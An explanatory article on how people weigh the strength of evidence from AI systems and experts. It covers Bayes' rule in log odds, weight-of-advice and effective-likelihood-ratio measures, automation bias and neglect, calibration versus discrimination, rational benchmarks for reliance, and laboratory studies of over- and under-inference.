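# How people weigh the strength of evidence from AI systems and experts

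## What it means to weigh evidence by its strength

Much of what people believe rests on evidence that someone or something else has interpreted for them. For example, a radiologist reads a scan, a fingerprint examiner reports a match, a scoring system puts a borrower in a risk category, or a language model answers a question about a contract. The person who receives the result usually cannot repeat the work and has to decide how far to change their mind. Psychologists, economists, forensic scientists and human–computer interaction researchers have studied how people make that decision. They can compare people's judgments with an exact rule from probability theory for how far a given piece of evidence should change a belief.

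### A flagged file

Suppose an insurance company's screening tool flags a claim, and an investigator must estimate how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. She knows from past audits that about 10% of claims of this type are fraudulent. That 10% is her prior, the probability she gives to fraud before she takes the flag into account. The probability she gives afterwards is her posterior.

The right distance between the two depends on the flag's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the flag is if the claim is fraudulent than if it is honest. If the tool puts this kind of flag on 10% of fraudulent claims and 2.5% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 4.

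The sum is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% prior is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century statistician Thomas Bayes, then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 100 would make the odds 100 to 9, or about 92%.

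Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good writes that the initial log odds plus the weight of the evidence equal the final log odds. Alan Turing gave this weight a unit at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre where Good also worked. A likelihood ratio of 10 is one ban, and a tenth of a ban is a deciban, which Good considered about the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. The strength of a piece of evidence is the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, whichever hypothesis it favours. The flag with a ratio of 4 has a strength of 6 decibans, and the flag with a ratio of 100 has 20.

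Percentage points are a poor measure of strength. As Good points out, a move from 1/2 to 3/4 and a move from 3/4 to 1 both add a quarter, but only evidence that removes all doubt could produce the move to 1. The number of points a flag adds also depends on the prior. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 21 points to a prior of 10%, 30 points to a prior of 50% and 7 points to a prior of 90%. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer in which a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 10. For an 80-year-old man with an assumed prior of 80%, a positive result raises the probability of cancer to about 98%. For a 25-year-old with an assumed prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%.

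Now suppose that the tool issues both kinds of flag, weak and strong, and that the investigator treats each as if its likelihood ratio were 20. She says 69% every time. She over-weights the weak flag, which warrants 31%, and under-weights the strong flag, which warrants 92%. A ratio of 20 is 13 decibans, exactly midway between the weak flag's 6 decibans and the strong flag's 20, so her two errors are equal and opposite on the log-odds scale.

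Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, describe the same extreme case, in which a person knows whether the news is for or against a claim but has no idea how strong it is, and so always updates as if it were of intermediate strength. Their model also covers people who have a rough idea of the strength. If they know their estimate is imperfect, they should adjust it towards a typical value, which produces a milder version of the same pattern. Insensitivity to strength can therefore come from a sensible response to uncertainty as well as from carelessness. The model assumes that people pay attention to the evidence and read its direction correctly, and Augenblick and colleagues do not offer it as an explanation of every case of over- or underreaction.

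### Right on average

The following table fills in the example for 10,000 claims.

| | Among 1,000 fraudulent claims | Among 9,000 honest claims | Likelihood ratio | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 500 | 45 | 100 | 92% |
| Weak flag | 100 | 225 | 4 | 31% |
| Either flag | 600 | 270 | 20 | 69% |
| No flag | 400 | 8,730 | 0.41 | 4% |

Of the 870 flagged claims, 69% are fraudulent. The investigator who says 69% each time is therefore perfectly calibrated on flagged claims, because her stated confidence matches the share that are fraudulent. But her confidence doesn't change at all with the strength of the evidence. If the company opens an inquiry whenever she puts the chance of fraud above 50%, it will open one on all 325 weakly flagged claims, and 225 of those claimants are honest.

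Her average trust in the tool is a separate matter. If she trusted it more, she might say 80% each time, and if she trusted it less, 40%, but the gap between her answers to a weak flag and a strong one would still be zero. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) observe that much research on trust in AI still measures trust as one overall, self-reported attitude, although calibration requires comparing that trust with how the system performs on concrete cases. When they asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI model's readings of skin lesions case by case, the participants could hardly separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or accuracy.

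Measuring what people do, rather than asking how they feel, can still fail to show whether they weigh evidence by its strength. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used the number of times a user follows an AI prediction to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, even though the concepts differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. An investigator who follows every AI flag scores very high on a count of agreement but never rejects a wrong flag.

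Telling right from wrong in this way is called discrimination, and a source can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. The ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives a similar example from medicine, in which a model predicts a 7% chance of an event for high-risk patients and 1% for low-risk patients, while the observed rates are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two groups correctly, but its numbers are useless as probabilities. In an AI system, poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. According to *Beyond Accuracy*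 (2025), developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. Rescaling would not help the investigator who always says 69%, because all her claims would still get the same number.

Sensitivity to evidence strength is how much a person's change of belief grows as the evidence gets stronger, and a person can discriminate well while having too little of it. A second investigator treats the weak flag as a ratio of 10 and the strong flag as a ratio of 40, so he says 53% and 82%. He always ranks strongly flagged claims above weakly flagged ones, so among flagged claims he discriminates as well as the flags allow. But his belief moves only 6 decibans further for the strong flag than for the weak one, when it should move 14 further. A study that checked only his ranking would miss this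 error, and he too would open an inquiry on every weakly flagged claim.

### Direction, strength and the reliability of the source

It is often obvious which conclusion a piece of evidence supports, but not how strongly. In NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives an example with two bags of candy. One holds 45 caramels and 55 red candies, the other 55 caramels and 45 green ones, and a person draws one piece without knowing which bag it came from. A red or green candy identifies the bag. A caramel favours the bag with more caramels, but it should raise the probability of that bag only from 50% to 55%. Ignoring the caramel because the change is so small would also be an error.

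People can also change their beliefs in the wrong direction. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman on the 2010 American midterm elections. Some participants read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in a close race. They rated a Republican takeover of the House less likely (56.3 out of 100) than participants who had read nothing (64.8), although a separate group agreed that the endorsement was mild evidence in favour of a takeover. The researchers attribute this to the single weak reason crowding out other reasons people might have thought of.

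Reliability concerns the process that produced the evidence, and it sets a limit on strength. Forensic DNA shows how low that limit can be. Suppose that a laboratory reports a match between a suspect and a crime-scene sample, and that one unrelated person in a billion shares the profile. The match appears to have a likelihood ratio of a billion. But laboratories also make mistakes, and Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, argue that even a small chance of a false positive can matter a great deal. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio of its report is

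1 / [m + f × (1 − m)]

where m is the probability that an unrelated person shares the profile and f is the probability that the laboratory reports a match where none exists. With m at one in a billion and f at one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000. For a suspect whose prior probability of being the source was one in 10,000, a ratio of a billion would mean near certainty. A ratio of 1,000 means about 9%.

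A reliable source can also provide weak evidence. If a reliable clerk reports that a claim arrived on a Monday, the investigator can be sure that it did, but this should hardly change her view of whether the claim is fraudulent, because honest and fraudulent claims arrive on Mondays about equally often.

### Evidence that repeats what the reader already knows

The discussion so far assumes that the flag gives the investigator new information. Suppose instead that she has already noticed that the repair bill comes from a garage with a history of inflated invoices. This fact has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it has raised her estimate from 10% to 31%. The tool then issues its weak flag, which also has a ratio of 4. If the flag rests on something unrelated to the garage, she should multiply her odds by 4 again, which brings her estimate to 64%. If the tool flagged the claim because of the garage,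 the flag adds nothing and she should stay at 31%. Good's rule of addition still holds, but it requires her to weigh the second item given that she already knows the first.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of an AI system's output as how much it can reduce a person's expected loss beyond what their own information already allows. An accurate system that mostly repeats the person's evidence has little marginal value. Conversely, when a disease is very rare, the doctor's observations and the system's output may together justify treatment even though neither does alone. If people count shared evidence twice, an informative output can make their decisions worse than no output at all, particularly when the system is weak and the overlap is moderate. This is a mathematical result about a hypothetical decision-maker,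 but Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people do neglect the double-counting problem. A later section discusses the same neglect in doctors.

Dependence between sources matters more as their number grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number tends to stay low however many sources are added. In the simplest case, where the estimates are equally precise and all their errors correlate at 0.5, any number of sources is worth less than two independent ones. Ten experts who trained on the same cases, or ten AI models that learned from the same text, may therefore be worth much less than ten independent sources.

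When the overlap is small, however, a person should give the output a lot of weight, and people may fail to do so. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), AI predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. The model and the people appeared to rely on different cues, yet people's decisions carried only about 30% when they could see the predictions.

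### What a bare verdict leaves out

To weigh an output correctly, the investigator needs a prior for claims like this one. She also needs to know how often the tool gives exactly this output for fraudulent and for honest claims, including when it is mistaken, and roughly which facts it used. She needs all this even when the tool gives a probability, because that probability already includes a prior. If the tool gives a 40% chance of fraud and its developers assumed that 10% of claims are fraudulent, the evidence behind that figure has a likelihood ratio of 6. If they assumed 2%, the ratio is about 33, and an investigator whose own prior is 10% should put the chance of fraud at 78%.

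A bare verdict gives her even less information. If the tool reports both weak and strong flags as "flagged", that word has a likelihood ratio of 20, and 69% is the best answer she can give. However careful she is, her answer can't reflect the strength of the flag because the display doesn't show it.

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) models a fasting blood sugar test for diabetes with a cut-off of 98 mg/dL and a prior of 10%. A "positive" result has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the probability of diabetes to 57%. But a reading of exactly 98 has a ratio of only 2.68, which raises the probability to 23%, while on the same assumptions a reading of 110 would have a ratio of roughly 950. Negative results taken together lower the probability to about 5%, yet a reading between 93 and 98 has a ratio of 1.17, which is very slight evidence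 for diabetes. A doctor told only that such a reading was "negative" would lower the probability when they should raise it slightly.

The probability behind a label such as "high risk" also changes from place to place. In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014) gathered 57 samples, totalling 13,045 participants, in which clinicians or researchers had used a standard instrument to assess the risk of violence. Such instruments rank people fairly well. In about 70% of comparisons, a person who later became violent had scored higher than one who did not. The median rate of violence among "high risk" patients was 12.9% a year, but half of the samples had rates below 6.5% or above 19.0%. Part of this variation followed the local base rate, as expected from Bayes' rule. For every percentage point of violence among the other patients in a sample,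 the odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7%. Judges and practitioners still prefer categories to numbers, according to *The case against categorical risk estimates*, although there is no consensus about what level of risk "high" means.

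## How over-weighting and under-weighting are measured

To show that someone over-weights or under-weights evidence, researchers must compare the weight the person gave it with the weight it deserved. How they measure the weight given depends on whether the person answers with a quantity, a probability, or a decision to accept or reject advice. The weight the evidence deserved is often harder to establish, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

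### Weight of advice

In many experiments on advice, a participant estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice 140 and the final estimate 115, the weight of advice is 15/40, or 0.375. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

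Whether 0.375 is too low depends on the adviser. If neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is

(person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (adviser's error)²]

where "error" means the standard deviation of each party's errors. An adviser who is exactly as accurate as the participant deserves a weight of 0.5. An excellent adviser, whose errors are half as large, deserves 0.8, and a poor one, whose errors are twice as large, deserves 0.2. A participant who gives both of these advisers 0.375 under-weights the excellent one, over-weights the poor one and shows no sensitivity to the difference. But a study that reported only the average would find a weight of 0.375 where 0.5 was best, which looks like a mild general reluctance to take advice. A participant who adopted the advice completely on three questions out of eight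 and ignored it on the other five would also average 0.375. A later section gives the averages that experiments have found.

The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic values when the two are close. It is also misleading when the advice is a probability. Suppose a doctor and an AI system both start from a prior of 50% and have independent evidence. The doctor's evidence takes her to 70%, and the AI's takes it to 75%. Together they justify odds of 7/3 × 3, or 7 to 1, which is 87.5%. The correct final estimate is therefore higher than the advice, and reaching it would give a weight of 3.5. If the doctor moved only to 75%, her weight would be 1, which looks like complete trust even though she under-weighted the AI's evidence.

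### Effective likelihood ratio

For probabilities, it is better to work out how strong the person took the evidence to be. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review of forensic research, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) use

effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

Someone who moves from 20% to 60% goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 1.5, so their effective likelihood ratio is 6. If the expert reported a ratio of 100, that person should have moved to 96%, and gave the evidence about 8 decibans of weight instead of 20.

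The number does not show why they did so. They may have misunderstood the expert, or understood but doubted the result. For example, someone who thinks a laboratory reports false matches about 16% of the time should treat a reported ratio of 100 as about 6, by the formula in the previous section.

The answer scale can also create apparent under-weighting. Morrison and colleagues point out that if people answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest possible effective ratio is 9,801, which requires moving from 1% to 99%. From a prior of 20%, the maximum is 396. A juror who perfectly understood a ratio of a million would therefore seem to under-weight it. Asking for odds instead of percentages avoids this ceiling. Answers of 0% or 100% imply an infinite ratio, and the reviewers had to leave out 15 such cases when they reanalysed one set of data.

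A person can reach the correct ratio through faulty reasoning. In the prosecutor's fallacy, someone hears that a match is 100 times more probable if the suspect is the source, and concludes that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be the source than not. If their prior odds were even, Bayes' rule gives the same answer, so the researcher cannot tell the fallacy from correct reasoning. Another problem is that some studies take priors from one group of people and posteriors from another. Morrison and colleagues question the validity of this, since no participant gives both.

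### Regression in log odds

An effective likelihood ratio describes one response to one piece of evidence. When people respond to evidence of several strengths, a researcher can fit a line:

strength the person gave it = intercept + slope × actual strength

The intercept measures general trust, or how far a person moves regardless of the strength of the evidence, and the slope measures sensitivity to that strength. A person who weighs evidence correctly has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The fraud investigator who says 69% for every flag has an intercept of 13 decibans and a slope of 0. Her colleague, who says 53% for a weak flag and 82% for a strong one, has an intercept of 7.4 decibans and a slope of 0.43. His line crosses the correct one at 13 decibans, so he over-weights evidence weaker than that and under-weights stronger evidence.

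Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use a line of this kind to describe how people interpret an AI system's stated confidence:

log odds the person gives that the AI is right = intercept + slope × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

The participants began with an estimated average intercept of 0.60 and an average slope of 0.69, on a natural log-odds scale. Someone with those values would treat a stated confidence of 90% as 89%, 50% as 65%, and 10% as 29%.

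A person who already has information of their own needs two slopes. The economist David Grether introduced the standard form, and Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapted it to radiologists who see an AI's predictions:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + d × log odds from the person's own information

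Bayes' rule requires b, the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, and d, the weight she gives her own, to both be 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. For example, suppose that a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 10. She should say 71%. If b is 0.5 and d is 1, she says 44%, which is automation neglect. If both are 0.5, she says 61%. She then under-weights the AI's evidence and her own reading equally, so she shows neither automation bias nor automation neglect. Because the definitions only compare b with d, a radiologist with a b of 1.5 and a d of 2 would count as neglecting the AI even though she over-weighted its evidence.

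The likelihood ratio in the formula must take into account what the person already knows. The investigator who had already noticed the garage's inflated invoices was right not to change her estimate when the tool's flag was based on the same fact. A researcher who assumed that the flag was new information would estimate her b at 0 and wrongly diagnose extreme automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues call the opposite error, treating overlapping evidence as independent, signal dependence neglect. To measure it (in an experiment described in a later section), they needed each radiologist's assessment of the same case with and without the AI, because researchers cannot directly observe what a radiologist sees in an X-ray.

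### Accepting and rejecting advice

Often the person gives no probability and simply accepts or rejects the advice. Researchers then borrow a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, look only at cases where the person's initial judgement differs from the AI's. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that the person accepts in those cases, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The two measures are

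d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. The value of d′ measures how well the person discriminates between right and wrong advice, and c measures their general readiness to accept it. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting.

Someone who accepts right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, and a c of about −0.55. The low d′ means they are rather poor at telling right advice from wrong, and the negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. With the same d′ and a c of zero, they would accept about 62% of right advice and 38% of wrong advice.

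Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how often such a person will be right in the end. It applies to questions with two possible answers, and it assumes that the person and the AI make their errors independently and that the person never changes their mind when the AI agrees with them:

accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − P) × A × HR

If a person working alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 56% of cases. The person is right and rejects wrong advice in another 5.6%, and is wrong but accepts right advice in 19.2%. The person's final accuracy with the AI's advice is therefore 80.8%.

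If the person accepted all the advice, they would be right 80% of the time, so their own judgement adds less than one percentage point. Removing their lean towards accepting would lower their accuracy to 79.4%, with acceptance rates of 62% for right advice and 38% for wrong advice. Someone with this d′ should instead lean further towards accepting. The best acceptance rates are about 89% for right advice and 73% for wrong advice, which give an accuracy of 81.0%. In signal detection, c is called the response "bias", but a c of zero is best only if the AI is right in half of the disagreements, and in this example it is right in 63% of them.

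*Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with one in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. If the second person is as accurate as the first and everyone's errors are independent, the formula becomes

accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × P + (1 − P) × A × P

which gives 82.6% for the same numbers. A later section discusses whether the procedure helps in practice.

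The signal detection measures leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, which make up 6% of cases in the example. They also require an initial judgement, which many experiments do not collect. Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance in four of their ten datasets by comparing a group that saw the AI's advice with a group that did not. If 40% of unaided people disagreed with the AI on a case but only 28% of aided people did, they would infer that 30% of those who initially disagreed had accepted the advice. This group estimate cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

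### Calibration and discrimination

When people state a probability for each case, researchers often use expected calibration error. They group together cases with similar stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the confidence and the share that turned out right, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all cases) × |share right − stated confidence|

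On flagged claims, the investigator who always says 69% has an expected calibration error of zero. Her colleague says 53% for weakly flagged claims, of which 31% are fraudulent, and 82% for strongly flagged claims, of which 92% are fraudulent. His expected calibration error is about 14 percentage points. He scores much worse on this measure, although only he responds to the strength of the flag.

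Measures of discrimination rank the two investigators in the opposite order. The most common is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. On flagged claims, the investigator who always says 69% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Her colleague has an AUC of 0.83, the highest possible from the flags, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings.

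The mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for no fraud) reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The investigator who always says 69% scores 0.214, her colleague scores 0.151, and someone who gave the correct 31% and 92% would score 0.127. The score alone does not show whether poor calibration or poor discrimination caused a poor score.

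Calibration error is harder to interpret when people answer only yes or no. Li and Steyvers compared the AI's accuracy at each confidence level with the share of trials on which participants judged it to be correct, and paid a small bonus for each correct judgement. If the AI is right 80% of the time at some level, a participant earns the most on average by saying "correct" every time, but this produces a calibration error of 20 points at that level.

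### The five CASOC indicators

Forensic researchers study whether jurors and other lay people understand an expert's statement about the strength of evidence. They group tests of understanding under five indicators, known as CASOC.

| Indicator | What the person must do |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Give equal weight to evidence of equal strength |
| Ability | Apply the statistical evidence or principles to a new problem |
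| Sensitivity | Give more weight to stronger evidence and less to weaker |
| Orthodoxy | Update beliefs as Bayes' rule requires |
| Coherence | Respond logically, without errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy |

Sensitivity is a weaker standard than orthodoxy. On the log-odds line, sensitivity requires only a slope above zero, while orthodoxy requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Someone who treats a reported ratio of 100 as 2, and a reported ratio of a million as 3, is still sensitive. Morrison and colleagues suggest that sensitivity might be considered necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

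The test is even easier to pass in most of the studies they reviewed, because these presented only two likelihood ratios. A juror who sorted all evidence into "weak" and "strong" would pass if the two ratios fell on opposite sides of the dividing line, and would fail if both fell on the same side. The reviewers think something like this may explain the results, with the line somewhere between 100 and 450. Testing the idea requires at least three or four different strengths of evidence, and preferably more.

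### Following the AI is not always a bias

Most of these measures describe what a person did, so deciding whether it was an error requires a standard for what they should have done. Frequent agreement with an AI is weak evidence of error if the AI is usually more accurate than the person. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have seemed blindly trusting, but would have been right far more often than people were on their own.

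A dispute over an experiment on "anchoring" shows how much measurements of over-weighting depend on the standard used. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number or answer and adjust too little. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) modelled it with a version of the log-odds formula in which an exponent above 1 on the AI's prediction means the person gives it too much weight. They then asked 47 online workers to use an AI's prediction to help them predict whether students would pass or fail a course.

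The experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the 15 training examples to match that figure. Its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. In the main part of the experiment, they also reversed eight correct predictions, so the AI was right on only 21 of 36 trials (58%) instead of 29 (81%). Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each trial. Those with 10 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time, and those with 25 seconds did so 67% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

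The researchers stated a high accuracy for the AI because the training was short and they wanted to induce anchoring. They argued that a gap between stated and actual accuracy is realistic, because an AI system may be used on data that differ from its test data. They planted errors because they needed cases where participants knew enough to correct the AI, and they limited the number so that participants would not lose trust in it.

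The economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that people who rely on what the experimenters told them are not showing a bias. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for students who pass and students who fail. The stated accuracy of 85% then gives its prediction a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. A participant whose own reading of the record makes the opposite answer four times as likely should still give the AI's answer a 59% chance and follow it. At the actual accuracy of 58%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4, and the same participant should give the AI's answer only a 26% chance. A researcher who used the 58% figure as the standard would estimate the participant's exponent at about 5 and see severe anchoring, even though the participant correctly applied Bayes' rule to the accuracy they were given.

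Collins makes a similar objection to a second experiment in the same paper, with 479 participants and an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its prediction did worse than people who worked alone, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harm from anchoring. But participants could have avoided any such loss only by ignoring the AI completely, and when it was right they did better than people who worked alone. Overall, the groups with AI help were right 61% to 62% of the time and the unaided group 62%. *Deciding Fast and Slow* acknowledges that anchoring helps when the AI is correct, but Collins is right that losses on the AI's errors, taken alone, cannot show that people trusted it too much.

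Collins's critique shows that the experiments cannot establish that participants over-weighted the AI, but not that they weighed it correctly. The finding about time is partly separate from this dispute because the experimenters randomised the order of the time limits. Disagreement on the 28 trials without planted errors stayed near 10% whatever the time limit, which suggests that extra time helped participants spot errors and did not simply make them more sceptical. The evidence is thin, however. Collins notes that the effect barely reaches statistical significance, and he suspects a mistake in the 10% figure because it is so low.

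### A rational benchmark

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) propose that researchers should call a decision flawed only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response. Participants need to know how common each outcome is, how the AI's output relates to the outcomes, and how the researchers will score their answers. Researchers should then judge each decision against the best one possible with that information, regardless of what happens afterwards. For the students' results, the standard is the best use of an AI that is supposedly 85% accurate.

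A good decision can have a bad outcome. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gives an example in which a person loses 50 points for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 100 points for going without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is 40%, the expected loss is 30 points with the umbrella and 40 without it. Taking the umbrella is therefore the right decision, but a researcher who scored it only against the weather would record an error on the 60% of days that are dry.

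Few experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants a fully specified problem in at least one condition.

The common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, has a similar weakness. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that it can lead to contradictions. Suppose again that a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, but that when the two disagree, the person now accepts 70% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. The person is then right 78.4% of the time. They would do better by always following the AI, so they seem to rely on it too little. But they accept wrong advice in 8.4% of all cases and reject right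 advice in only 7.2%, so judged by their errors, they seem to rely on it too much.

Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by measuring how much accuracy or money people lose through each kind of error. Their baseline is the result of always following the person's own recommendation or always following the AI's, whichever is better overall. Their benchmark is the result of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them. They divide the gap between this benchmark and the person's actual result into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases, and they measure it by comparing the person with a rational decision-maker who accepts the AI's advice as often as the person does. They report both losses as fractions of the distance between baseline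 and benchmark.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In a reanalysis using this method, participants did accept the AI's answers more often than the benchmark, but this barely hurt their performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In the hotel review experiment, the benchmark performed only slightly better than the AI alone. Participants could add almost nothing to the AI's verdicts, so the task was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

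The result still depends on how much information the benchmark assumes the cases contain. The person in the earlier example, who accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, accepts the AI's answer in 73% of disagreements and is right 80.8% of the time. If the cases contain enough information to tell exactly when the AI is right, a rational decision-maker would accept its answer in 63% of disagreements and be right 94% of the time. By that standard, the person over-relies on the AI and loses 13.2 percentage points of accuracy, 3.6 from reliance loss and 9.6 from discrimination loss. But if the cases contain no more information than the person has already extracted, the best policy is to accept the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements, which gives 81.0% accuracy. By that standard, the same person under-relies on the AI and loses only 0.2 points.

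Researchers rarely know how well a rational person could do with the available information, because a hotel review or an X-ray may contain clues that nobody has identified. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they treat the outcome of every case in the data as knowable, which exaggerates what a rational person could achieve. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and use only the information these groups provide. Their main results use the upper limit, and they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

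## Laboratory experiments in which the strength of the evidence is known

In experiments with coins and cards, researchers choose the odds themselves, so they can calculate the right answer exactly, whereas with X-rays or hotel reviews they can only set limits on how well a rational person could do.

Early experiments of this kind seemed to contradict one another. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards concluded that people change their beliefs too little in response to evidence, a tendency psychologists called conservatism. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people, including some with training in statistics, are far too confident in the conclusions they draw from small samples.

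### Extreme samples and large samples

Dale Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that both findings arise from one habit of responding to how extreme the evidence is and paying too little attention to how much of it there is or how reliable it is. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) gives the example of a letter of recommendation, whose readers attend to the warmth of the praise and too little to the writer's credibility. The figures below come from a draft of the paper enclosed with an earlier report of the same title (Tversky, 1990).

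In the main task, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, but they did not know which side. They saw results such as 4 heads and 1 tail, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers won $20.

Each head is 1.5 times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and each tail cancels out one head. The calculation is therefore

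log likelihood ratio = number of spins × [(heads − tails) / number of spins] × log 1.5

Griffin and Tversky called the number of spins the "weight" of the evidence, and the difference between heads and tails divided by the number of spins its "strength". The log likelihood ratio, which measures the overall strength of the evidence, is proportional to the product of the two, so the number of spins cancels out and only the difference between heads and tails matters. Three heads in a row are therefore as strong overall as 10 heads and 7 tails, with a likelihood ratio of 3.4 in each case.

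| Result | Spins | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 9 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 17 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 heads, 2 tails | 9 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 heads, 6 tails | 17 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 33 | 88% | 60% |

The students gave too much weight to small, one-sided samples and too little to large, mixed ones. They ranked some evidence in the wrong order. The typical student went to only 60% after the 33 spins but to 85% after three heads in a row, although the 33 spins are stronger evidence. In the draft's regression, doubling the extremeness of a sample doubled the change in log odds, as it should. Doubling the number of spins should have had the same effect, but it increased the change by only about 12%.

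This would explain the older disagreement. Edwards showed people large samples of moderately one-sided evidence, whereas Tversky and Kahneman asked about fairly large effects in small samples.

Sixteen students is a very small sample, but later work found related patterns. Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, varied extremeness and sample size separately in two simple perceptual tasks. Extremeness and sample size had about equal effects on how long people took to choose, but people gave too much weight to extremeness when they rated their confidence. People may therefore use sample size when they make a choice and still neglect it when they say how sure they are.

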